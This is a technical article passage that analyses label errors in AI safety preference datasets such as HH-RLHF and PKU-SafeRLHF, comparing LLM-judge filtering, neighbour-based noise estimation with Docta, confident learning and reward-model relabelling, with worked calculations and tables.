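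where $C$ is the cost. (Ji and colleagues print only the last two terms, but describe them as additions to the usual pairwise loss.) The first term puts the answers in the right order. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose both answers are unsafe and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The ordering term adds 0.13 to the loss and the other two terms add 0.36. If both costs fall by 4, to −1 and −3, their order and the gap between them stay the same, so the ordering term still adds 0.13. But the model now classifies both unsafe answers as safe, so the other two terms add 4.36.

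Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' training method, then raises the language model's helpfulness score while trying to keep its average cost at or below zero. Zero seems to roughly mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade answers on a four-point scale, with 3 or lower counting as unsafe, a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4.

The separate labels were also associated with better results. After training on single preferences, the Llama 2 model beat its original version on harmlessness in 88.6% of comparisons. With separate rankings and Safe RLHF, it won 94.0% of comparisons and also improved on helpfulness. But for the original Alpaca model, the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. Ji and colleagues changed the training method along with the labels, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

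### What one AI judge found in 92,840 pairs

DPO can't use safety labels, so anyone using it to train for safety has to select which pairs to train on. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) selected pairs with an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which classified every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They kept a pair only if the judge classified the chosen answer as safe and the rejected one as unsafe.

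In the PKU data, the judge classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe, and 16.0% of the pairs were kept. In HH-RLHF, it classified 6.6% of the chosen answers as unsafe, but it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe, so 8.0% of the pairs were kept. The merged dataset has 10,931 pairs.

These percentages look like evidence of very poor labels. But they also allow a calculation that Kumar and colleagues don't report. In the PKU data, 17.8% of the chosen answers were safe. The team kept 16.0% of the pairs, so both answers were safe in the remaining 1.8%. Since 2.1% of the rejected answers were safe in total, only about 0.3% of the pairs had an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one. The same steps work for HH-RLHF:

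| Judge's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains labels that plainly favour the unsafe answer, roughly 140 pairs in the PKU data and 900 in HH-RLHF. Where the judge found a difference in safety between the two answers, the PKU label favoured the safe one about 50 times as often as the unsafe one, although Kumar and colleagues describe these labels as "effectively inverted". The ratio for HH-RLHF was worse, at a little over four to one. Some of the reversed pairs in HH-RLHF may be correct helpfulness labels, and others may be the judge's mistakes.

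Kumar and colleagues' example from the PKU data is therefore not typical. A user asks how to conceal a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer suggests hiding the plate in the boot of the car, while the rejected one includes the question "is there anything that would actually help?" Kumar and colleagues say the chosen answer assists with the crime and the rejected one doesn't. If they are right, the label is probably unsafe, but the pair belongs to the 0.3%, not the 81.9%.

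The figure of 82.2% also depends on a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Kumar and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 200 answers to prompts from safety benchmarks and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had labelled an unsafe answer safe. If it made errors at the same rates on the PKU answers, the true share of unsafe chosen answers would be about 84%. The same errors would also leave some unsafe answers among the chosen answers in the cleaned data. But none of the 200 test answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so these estimates are rough at best.

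The better check is to count how often the dataset's annotators ranked an answer as the safer of a pair but also marked it unsafe. Kumar and colleagues do not compare their figure with this count, although doing so would show how much it depends on the judge. Automatic judges can differ widely. When Ji and colleagues tested several on answers that their annotators had marked, Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe ones and OpenAI's Moderation API only 5%. A filter built on the Moderation API would have found hardly any unsafe chosen answers.

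The marks and the judge also apply different standards. GPT-4o-mini looked for dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The marks cover further subjects such as copyright and environmental damage, so the two can disagree without either misapplying its rules. (The marks contain errors of their own, too.)

The training results also don't show how much the filtering helped. Kumar and colleagues were mainly testing whether models learn better when they see easy pairs first, so they trained every model in their main comparison on filtered data. Ordinary DPO on these pairs cut the harmful responses of a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed from about 92% to 22% across three benchmarks. The resulting model also refused almost none of the safe prompts in XSTest, unlike the models in the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues. However, these models were much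 larger and newer than the audited ones, and there is no model trained on the unfiltered pairs to compare them with.

### Two labels that are correct but easy to misread

A correct ranking can still teach a model harmful behaviour when both answers are harmful, as in an HH-RLHF pair printed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026). The user asks for pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The chosen answer suggests finding someone gullible, telling them they have won the lottery, and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone. The rejected answer suggests filling the victim's locker with dog mess.

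The pair presumably comes from the red-teaming task, where the worker had to choose the more harmful answer. She chose the answer about the locker, which means only that she found the answer about theft less harmful. Another worker might think the theft answer is worse, but Anthropic gave workers no rule that either choice would break.

Because the comparison is only between the two pranks, a reward model can fit the label whether it scores both pranks above or below a refusal. The model has to learn how to score refusals from other pairs.

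The trouble starts when a developer treats "chosen" as "good". Many training recipes, including the one that Chehbouni and colleagues followed, begin by having the model imitate the chosen answers. The loss for that step is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

and the rejected answer doesn't appear in it. The comparison with the locker is gone, and the model simply learns to suggest the theft. Flipping the pair would make it imitate the locker prank instead. A sensible repair is to leave such answers out of the imitation step, or to add a refusal to the prompt and rank it above both.

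Helpfulness labels cause a different problem. Kumar and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one politely declines to give it. They take the label to mean that the refusal was less helpful.

If the pair comes from the helpfulness task, the worker did nothing wrong. She had to pick the more helpful reply and could reasonably prefer one that offered to continue. Her label becomes unsafe only when a developer uses it to train a model under a policy that protects people's home addresses. Flipping the label would suit that policy but would misrecord which reply she found more helpful. It is better to keep the label for training on helpfulness and collect a separate one for safety.

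But Kumar and colleagues don't say which task the pair came from. In the red-teaming task, the same prompt, answers and label would mean that the worker had picked the polite refusal as the *more harmful* reply, which would almost certainly be a slip. A developer therefore needs to know the task to tell a correct label from a mistake.

### Why equal refusal rates prove little

Mixing the two tasks can also mislead someone who studies the dataset as a whole. Oprea and Bâra found refusals in about 72–73% of chosen and rejected texts alike in HH-RLHF. They conclude that refusing has little effect on which answer people prefer.

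An overall average can't support that conclusion, because the two tasks may pull in opposite directions. By the count of Chehbouni and colleagues, about 73% of the data comes from the helpfulness task. Here is an invented example with 10,000 pairs:

| Task | Pairs | Chosen answers that refuse | Rejected answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7,300 | 730 (10%) | 1,460 (20%) |
| Red teaming | 2,700 | 1,620 (60%) | 891 (33%) |
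| Total | 10,000 | 2,350 (23.5%) | 2,351 (23.5%) |

In the helpfulness task, refusals are twice as common among rejected answers as among chosen ones. In the red-teaming task, they are nearly twice as common among chosen answers. Refusal is strongly related to preference in both tasks, but when the tasks are combined, the numbers of refusals among chosen and rejected answers differ by only one. Oprea and Bâra don't report the tasks separately, so it is unknown whether the real data show this pattern.

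A more basic problem is that their 72% refusal rate is hard to believe for a dataset made up mostly of ordinary requests for help. In the hand audit, 56% of the chosen red-teaming answers fell into the acceptable or unhelpful categories. Even if all of those were refusals, about 78% of the chosen answers in the helpfulness part would also have to be refusals for the overall rate to reach 72%.

Oprea and Bâra probably searched whole conversations rather than only the final answers. Their sample rows contain complete dialogues, and the average lengths they report, 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones, suggest the same. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so a refusal earlier in the conversation is counted in both. This alone would bring the two rates close together.

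If they detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, they would have picked up false matches. For example, one chosen reply in their sample begins "No, sorry!" and then defends a list of sexual pranks that the assistant had suggested earlier.

Despite these flaws, the refusal measure contained some useful information. When Oprea and Bâra added it to their best text-only reward model, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 72% to 74%. To find out how refusing affects a label, they would need to count refusals in the final replies only, separately for each task.

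## Finding wrong harm labels by comparing similar examples

Auditing labels by hand is slow, and an LLM judge applies its own standard. A quicker check uses only the labels already in the dataset. If a text is labelled "safe" but the most similar texts are labelled "unsafe", its label may be wrong.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to five sources: Jigsaw's Civil Comments (about two million online comments), the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's red-team transcripts, and Peking University's BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Civil Comments has seven kinds of label, such as toxicity and threat, and the team counted each as a separate dataset, making 11 in all. Their software, Docta, changed an average of 6.16% of the labels.

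Most of these are harm labels, which classify a single text as safe or unsafe. They still matter for preference training because developers use such labels to filter pairs, as Meta did for Llama 2, or to train a cost model, as with PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Estimating error rates from neighbours

Docta turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds each text's nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar embeddings. Zhu and colleagues assume that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, though the recorded labels can differ because annotators make mistakes.

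The noise transition matrix describes these mistakes. Each entry is the probability that a text with true label $i$ has the recorded label $j$:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the matrix has two unknowns:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a & a \\ b & 1-b \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row covers texts that are truly safe, and $a$ is the chance that annotators record one as unsafe. For example, BeaverTails had an "unsafe" label on the answer "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books." The second row covers unsafe texts, and $b$ is the chance that annotators record one as safe, which puts harmful text among the examples of good behaviour. The noise is uniform when $a = b$.

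Zhu and colleagues treat $a$ and $b$ as the same for every text in a dataset, and mistakes on neighbouring texts as independent. The rates then follow from how often neighbours' labels agree. Let $u$ be the true share of unsafe texts. Let $c_1$ be the share of texts recorded as unsafe, $c_2$ the share where the text and its nearest neighbour both have that label, and $c_3$ the share where the text and its two nearest neighbours all have it. Then

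$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= u(1-b) + (1-u)\,a \\ c_2 &= u(1-b)^2 + (1-u)\,a^2 \\ c_3 &= u(1-b)^3 + (1-u)\,a^3 \end{aligned}$$

Anyone with the dataset can count the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. In practice, Docta also counts mixed patterns, such as one safe label and two unsafe ones, and searches for the values that best fit all the counts.

Suppose 30% of texts are unsafe, annotators miss 20% of those, and they wrongly mark 5% of safe texts as unsafe. The three counts are then 27.5%, 19.4% and 15.4%. Without errors, all three would be 30%. An auditor who knows only the counts can use this decline to calculate the original rates.

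But the same three counts also fit a dataset where 70% of texts are unsafe, and where annotators label 95% of the unsafe texts as safe and 80% of the safe texts as unsafe. To rule this out, Docta has to assume that the labels are more often right than wrong.

### From rates to individual labels

Estimating how many labels are wrong and finding the wrong ones are separate problems, and *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of error-detection methods, treats them that way. Zhu and colleagues use the estimated rates to decide how many labels to flag and use the neighbours to choose which ones to flag.

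The number comes from Bayes' rule. For labels recorded as safe, the expected share of errors is

$$P(\text{truly unsafe} \mid \text{recorded safe}) = \frac{b\,u}{P(\text{recorded safe})}$$

In the example this is 0.06 / 0.725, or 8.3%. Out of 10,000 texts, annotators recorded 7,250 as safe, and about 600 of those are unsafe. The same calculation for the 2,750 texts recorded as unsafe gives 350 errors, or 12.7%. Annotators are four times as likely to mislabel an unsafe text as they are to mislabel a safe one, but an "unsafe" label is still less reliable than a "safe" label because safe texts are much more common.

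Docta then scores each label by how well it matches the neighbours' labels. If $q$ is the share of neighbours with the same recorded label, the score for two classes is

$$\text{score} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}}$$

A label that matches nine of its ten neighbours scores 0.99, and one that matches two of ten scores 0.24. Docta would flag the 600 lowest-scoring "safe" labels and the 350 lowest-scoring "unsafe" ones, then flip them. Docta doesn't need to train a model on the labels.

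### The estimates for each dataset

Civil Comments appears here with its toxicity labels only:

| Dataset | Safe texts recorded as unsafe (estimate) | Unsafe texts recorded as safe (estimate) | Labels Docta changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| Anthropic red-team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.1% |

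The last row would mean that the labels are no better than random. Zhu and colleagues mostly blame their own conversion of the data, which split each preference pair into two conversations and labelled the chosen one harmless and the rejected one harmful. If both were harmful, one label was wrong. A second cause is probably that the two conversations are often identical up to the last reply, so each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour, even though the conversion always gives them opposite labels.

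A similar problem affects the red-team transcripts. The team cut them into single exchanges and gave each exchange the rating of the whole conversation. One exchange where the assistant asks "What exactly do you need help with?" therefore got the label "harmful", although no annotator had judged that exchange harmful. The transcripts also seem to contain real mistakes. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) includes a transcript containing instructions for making a Molotov cocktail that was rated near the harmless end of the scale.

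The estimates for Civil Comments can't be right for the dataset as a whole. If annotators recorded 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones as toxic, at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label. Only 14% do. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. (They also counted a comment as toxic from a threshold of 30% of its raters, so some of these "errors" may be ordinary disagreements.)

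To compare datasets, the team condenses each matrix into a credibility score:

$$\Psi = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2K}}\,\lVert T - I\rVert_F$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $I$ is the matrix for perfect labels, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two classes, the score equals $1 - \sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which is 1 for perfect labels, 0.5 for labels chosen by coin toss and 0 if every label is reversed. Cleaning with Docta raised SafeRLHF's score from 0.88 to 0.93. Some of this improvement is automatic, because Docta changed labels to match their neighbours and the score measures how well neighbours match.

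### How many flags people confirmed

A better test is to ask people. Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators recheck 1,000 toxicity labels that Docta had flagged:

| Recorded label | Docta's label | Flags checked | Flags people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | Toxic | 903 | 342 (38%) |
| Toxic | Non-toxic | 97 | 73 (75%) |
| Both directions | | 1,000 | 415 (42%) |

Docta did much worse on the more dangerous error, toxic text labelled as non-toxic. Overall, people agreed with the original label more often than with Docta's.

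The annotators also checked 1,000 random labels that Docta had not flagged and found 189 errors. Flagged labels were therefore about twice as likely to be wrong, which makes them a sensible place to start a review. Zhu and colleagues report that Docta caught 68.7% of the errors (415 of 604), but that figure applies only to this sample, in which half the labels were flagged. Docta flagged 4.8% of the whole dataset. At the sample's error rates, every 10,000 labels would include about 200 errors among the 482 flagged and 1,800 among the rest, so Docta caught roughly 10% of all errors.

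A second check gave a much better result. The team drew 200 texts from each of three datasets, and an annotator labelled them after reading two ChatGPT models' answers and explanations. Measured against these labels, cleaning raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.3% on toxicity, from 89.3% to 95.9% on BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% on SafeRLHF.

The two checks are hard to reconcile. About 94% of the flags would have to be right for cleaning to raise toxicity accuracy by that much, but 42% were right in the larger check. The annotators probably had different ideas of toxicity, since the in-house group's findings imply that about 20% of the original labels were wrong, while the ChatGPT-assisted annotator put the figure at 9%. A sample of 200 also contains only about ten flagged toxicity labels. The larger check seems more trustworthy, but it didn't include chatbot data.

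Some of Docta's printed corrections also look like mistakes. In SafeRLHF, Docta changed "unsafe" to "safe" on an answer about vaccines and autism. The answer attributes autism to mercury and formaldehyde in vaccines before stating that no scientific evidence supports a causal link. The original label was right under any policy against medical misinformation.

Zhu and colleagues also ran Docta on whole preference pairs from the harmlessness data. They joined the two conversations in each pair into one text and labelled it by which conversation was more harmful. Docta flagged 5.4% of the pairs. In one, the user asked whom to steal money from, and the label marked the reply "You're not allowed to take money from anyone without their permission" as more harmful. The label is probably wrong, because the other reply also advised against stealing, but less firmly.

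Docta also flagged the licence-plate pair that Kumar and colleagues criticised. Kumar and colleagues print it as an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, but Zhu and colleagues list it under Anthropic's data, so one team may have named the wrong source. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many flagged pairs human reviewers confirmed, and they warn that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations is subjective.

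### Why a good detector still raises false alarms

Low confirmation rates are normal when errors are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the correct labels:

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |

Only 33% of the flags are real errors, because correct labels far outnumber wrong ones. Flipping every flagged label would fix 240 errors but create 485, raising the total from 300 to 545. Removing the flagged labels would cut the error rate from 3% to 0.65%, but would also discard 485 correct labels. That loss may be serious if many of them belong to an unusual kind of safe answer. Having people check all 725 flagged labels would avoid both problems, and they would read only 7% of the data.

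Automatically flipping flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are right. The in-house annotators judged that no more than half of Docta's toxicity flags were right.

There is a stronger case for using the flags to choose which comments people review. Zhu and colleagues calculate that Docta could reduce the work of finding toxic comments labelled non-toxic by about 90%, assuming that such comments make up 3% of the dataset. If they made up 10%, reviewers would find them more often by chance, and the same calculation would give a reduction of about 69%.

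### Training on the changed labels

The team then trained classifiers to recognise harmful text, once on the original labels and once on Docta's. These are the results for BERT, a small language model, and for Llama 2 on the pairs. Each entry gives accuracy before and after cleaning:

| Dataset | Each model tested on its own kind of label | Both tested on labels Docta left alone |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.4% → 92.1% | 91.6% → 92.1% |
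| SafeRLHF | 86.0% → 91.4% | 90.2% → 91.3% |
| Anthropic red-team | 79.3% → 82.1% | 82.1% → 82.9% |
| Harmlessness, split | 49.7% → 68.8% | 48.0% → 63.2% |
| Harmlessness, pairs (Llama 2) | 63.7% → 70.3% | 70.2% → 72.2% |

In the first column of results, the two models were tested on different labels. The model trained on original labels was tested on original labels, and the other on Docta's, which are easier to predict because they agree more with the labels of similar examples. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* calls it a fallacy to assume that test labels are correct just because they come from the same source as the training data. In the last column, both models were tested on the same labels, and the gain falls to about one point or less for three of the five datasets. However, that test leaves out all the disputed labels.

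Zhu and colleagues also tested toxicity classifiers on the 2,000 comments that people had rechecked. Cleaning raised BERT's F1 score from 47% to 54% and GPT-2's from 41% to 55%. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier finds with the share of comments it labels toxic that really are. Correctly labelled non-toxic comments don't count towards F1, so it can rise while accuracy falls. On the 1,000 flagged comments, Docta's labels have an F1 of 54% and the original labels only 10%, even though the original labels were right more often (58.5% of the time, against 41.5% for Docta's).

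All of these models classify text. The experiments don't show whether a chatbot trained on the cleaned labels would behave more safely.

### Confident learning: a classifier instead of neighbours

Confident learning uses a trained classifier to look for the same errors. The developer splits the data into parts, trains the classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels of the part left out, repeating this until every text has a prediction. Leaving each text out matters because a classifier trained on a wrong label may have memorised it.

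The method then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the classifier's average confidence in that label on the texts that have it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x)$$

$X_j$ is the set of texts with recorded label $j$, and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the held-out probability of that label for text $x$. If texts recorded as unsafe get an average probability of 0.7 for "unsafe", a text recorded as safe counts as a likely error if its probability of "unsafe" is 0.85, but not if it is 0.6. Counting these cases, along with texts recorded as unsafe that are likely to be safe, gives estimates of the error rates similar to those from comparing neighbours. MIT's lecture slides *Advanced Confident Learning* summarise the approach as counting examples, ranking them and removing the likely errors before the final training run. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for DPO keeps every label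 and changes the loss instead.

A classifier can learn differences that a general-purpose embedding may miss. For example, instructions for siphoning petrol and a refusal to give them are about the same subject, so their embeddings may be close even though their true labels differ. But training a classifier takes more resources, and the classifier can learn the annotators' habits along with the policy.

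Cleanlab, a company that sells error-detection software, ran its product on HH-RLHF in 2023. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, show two pairs in which they think the rejected answer was clearly better. In one, the rejected answer explains how to make a piñata, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. This is a vendor's illustration. The post gives no error count and no independent human check, and its examples concern helpfulness. (Zhu worked at Docta.ai, so the Docta audit wasn't disinterested either, but it reports the checks that count against it.)

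### When the neighbours are wrong too

Similar texts can also be harder to label. *REAL* (2024) used embeddings to measure the similarity between the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair, and had GPT-4 relabel samples of 200 pairs. GPT-4 disagreed with the recorded choice more often when the answers were similar. Some of those disagreements may be GPT-4's mistakes, since similar answers are harder for a judge model to compare too.

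Neighbour comparison can't detect an error most annotators share, which is its biggest weakness. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with a correct refusal, annotators voted against 800 of the refusals. If each pair's ten nearest neighbours come from the same group, a wrong label matches about eight of them and scores 0.97, while a correct label matches about two and scores 0.24. Docta would therefore flag the 200 correct labels first, and flipping them would leave all 1,000 votes against refusing.

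The estimated error rates wouldn't reveal the problem either. The group's votes fit equally well whether refusing is right and annotators erred 80% of the time, or complying is right and they erred 20% of the time. Docta's assumption that labels are mostly right leads it to the second explanation. Confident learning depends on a similar condition and, according to MIT, works as long as annotators give each class its correct label more often than any other.

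Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix separately for groups of similar texts. This would help if annotators mislabelled, say, 30% of refusals and 2% of everything else, because a single matrix averages the two rates. It wouldn't help if they mislabelled 80% of refusals. In that case, an auditor who checked 20 random refusal pairs, flagged or not, against the labelling policy would find about 16 wrong labels. But she would first have to suspect refusals, or have a method that searches the data for systematic preferences.

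## Rechecking HH-RLHF with reward models and language-model judges

Comparing neighbours finds only labels that differ from those around them. Several research groups have instead used reward models or LLM judges to compare the answers in HH-RLHF's pairs again. They flag pairs where the model's choice conflicts strongly with the human label, then remove those pairs or flip their labels. This brings in an outside standard, which may not be the right one for safety. Relabelling with a model that judges helpfulness well can still turn correct safety labels into unsafe ones, and most of these groups don't report enough detail to rule that out.

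### Ranking labels by reward margin

The reward margin of a labelled pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. With $M$ reward models, the average margin is

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[r_j(x,y_c) - r_j(x,y_r)\big]$$

where $r_j$ is the score from model $j$. A negative average means that the models, taken together, favour the rejected answer. If four models give margins of 0.4, −1.1, −0.9 and −0.8, the average is −0.6, so the label looks suspect even though the first model supports it.

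*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) traces this method to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang et al., 2024). Wang and colleagues trained eight reward models on the dataset they wanted to check, averaged their margins for each pair, and treated the pairs with the lowest averages as probably mislabelled.

Averaging reduces the quirks of individual training runs. Like Docta's neighbour comparison, it can't catch an error that most annotators share, because all eight models learn from the same labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 correct refusals, the models would all learn to prefer complying, and the method would flag the 200 correct labels as errors.

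### Eight reward models vote on each label

One way round this is to use reward models trained elsewhere. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, took eight public models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and counted how many agreed with each HH-RLHF label:

| Models that agreed with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
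|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% |

Most of the models disagreed with 39% of the harmlessness labels, compared with 21% of the helpfulness labels. But at least five of the eight models had HH-RLHF in their training data and could have learned its mistakes, so the check wasn't entirely independent.

To find out what lay behind the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 pairs from each row of the table, half from each task. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their choices. Unlike Anthropic's workers, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The team then sorted the unreliable cases by cause:

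| Cause | Labels no model supported | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Whether a visitor to San Diego would rather go shopping or see the zoo is a question of taste. Annotators with different criteria value different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question. Those with different thresholds notice the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is.

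Based on these causes, Yeh and colleagues flipped every label that no model supported, removed harmlessness pairs with one to three supporting votes (because both answers were often bad), and kept the rest. They justify the flips by saying that 64% of human mistakes fall in the group with no support, but their figures show instead that 64% of the disputed labels in that group were mistakes. The percentages in the column fit 21 mistakes among 33 disputed pairs. If that is right, only about half of the 40 sampled labels were clear mistakes, which is a weak basis for flipping 7% of the dataset.

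Yeh and colleagues give an example of a mistaken label where flipping it may do little for safety. A user who is tying someone up asks whether kicking him in the face would make him fight less. The chosen answer rambles about aliens, and the rejected one says a kick would probably provoke him. The rejected answer is better, as Yeh and colleagues argue, but it still advises a user who is restraining somebody, so flipping the label improves the ranking without giving the model an example of a refusal.

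Yeh and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o rated its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data 77% of the time. A separate reward model gave its answers an average score of 7.32, against 5.30 for the original model's. But flipping every label with three or fewer supporting votes produced a model that scored 7.40, so sorting the labels by cause brought no advantage on this measure.

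These results combine harmlessness and helpfulness prompts. An invented example shows what an average like this can hide:

| Pairs | Wrong labels before cleaning | Wrong labels after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 helpfulness | 1,500 (20.5%) | 700 (9.6%) |
| 2,700 harmlessness | 540 (20.0%) | 800 (29.6%) |
| 10,000 in total | 2,040 (20.4%) | 1,500 (15.0%) |

Cleaning can remove a quarter of all errors while making the safety labels much worse. There is no evidence that this happened to Yeh and colleagues' data, but their published results don't rule it out, because they don't report whether the flips favoured refusing or complying. The rule also removes about 31% of the harmlessness pairs and no helpfulness pairs, which cuts the harmlessness share of the dataset from roughly 26% to 20%.

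### GPT-4 relabels the data

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 as a judge to make a cleaned version of HH-RLHF called CHH-RLHF. They asked it four times which answer in each pair was better. They classified a pair as "same" if at least three judgments matched the human label, and as "opposite" if at least three went against it. They kept both groups and removed pairs with a two-two split, empty or identical answers, or toxic content.

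GPT-4 agreed with 51,714 labels in the training data and disagreed with 20,938, or 29% of the pairs the team kept. The team removed only 634 pairs as toxic.

On the harmlessness test set, GPT-4 agreed with 799 labels and opposed 485 (38%). The team removed another 903 pairs as toxic, which is 39% of the test set, compared with 0.8% of the training data.

This is probably because the training figures cover few or no harmlessness pairs. They add up to 76,256, less than half of HH-RLHF's 160,800. The figures for the "mixed" test set also suggest this, because they almost equal the combined figures for two helpfulness test sets (3,475 "same" labels against 3,470, and 39 toxic pairs against 37). The 29% is therefore probably a result about helpfulness rather than the error rate for safety labels.

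GPT-4's instructions were to make no choice if both answers were toxic or harmful, and otherwise to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. Under that rule, it could prefer a detailed answer with some harmful content to a short refusal, even where a labelling policy would put safety first. So some of the 485 opposed labels may have been correct. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of GPT-4's choices favoured the safer answer.

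After DPO on the cleaned data, LLaMA 7B's average score rose from −9.7 to −8.9 on harmlessness prompts and from −9.4 to −9.0 on helpfulness prompts. Separate averages are better evidence than a single one, but the scores came from a reward model, Starling-34B, that agreed with only 77% of the cleaned harmlessness labels. GPT-J, another reward model that researchers had used, agreed with 45%, below the 50% expected by chance.

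### Spending human labels where the margin is lowest

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses reward-model margins and human help to correct an LLM's labels. The LLM labels all the pairs, then the team trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by margin. Labels with high margins mostly match human judgement, while those with the lowest margins often don't.

The sorted margins form a curve, and the team uses the bend near its top to set a cut-off. If the bend is at a margin of +3, the method flips every label with a margin below −3 without human review. People then check labels from −3 upwards, where the reward model is less certain. The team trains the next reward model on their corrections and the LLM labels that look most reliable, then repeats the cycle.

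Xu and colleagues report that this matches full human annotation with only 6–7% of the human work. For safety, the automatic flips are the weak point, because a strongly negative margin can mean either that the LLM made a mistake or that it correctly labelled an unusual case. A reward model that has learned from many similar requests where complying was better may give a strongly negative margin to a correct label on a rare request that calls for a refusal. Having people check a random sample of the automatic flips would show how often this happens.

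### Removing usually beats flipping

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. Here are the average scores for the methods that use judges or reward models:

| Method | HH-RLHF, removed | HH-RLHF, flipped | PKU-SafeRLHF, removed | PKU-SafeRLHF, flipped |
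|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o opposes the label | 6.11 | 5.77 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| Low average margin | 6.33 | 5.25 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| All six reward models oppose it | 6.28 | 6.84 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Most of the six oppose it | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8.48 | 3.18 |

Without cleaning, the scores were 6.00 on HH-RLHF and 6.32 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Five methods had both a removing and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, removing scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons.

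Flipping a label makes sense only if the other answer should be preferred, and neither should be if both are harmful or the prompt is too vague to answer well. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them created new errors.

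A committee of reward models may do better than a single judge because its votes tend to split when both answers are harmful. Yeh and Li think this split makes the pair more likely to be removed. GPT-4o has to pick one of the two answers, and about half the time it picks the one already marked as chosen, so the pair stays in the data.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are a reason for caution about a general rule. Removing pairs whose labels most reward models contradicted raised the score to 8.48, but removing only those that all six contradicted, a smaller and supposedly more certain set, lowered it to 3.27. Yeh and Li don't explain this, but they acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't measure how many errors each method found or how many good labels it flagged. Their main comparison also gives only one score per dataset, so the HH-RLHF results don't show what happened to the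 harmlessness pairs.

### Testing a label with examples from its neighbours

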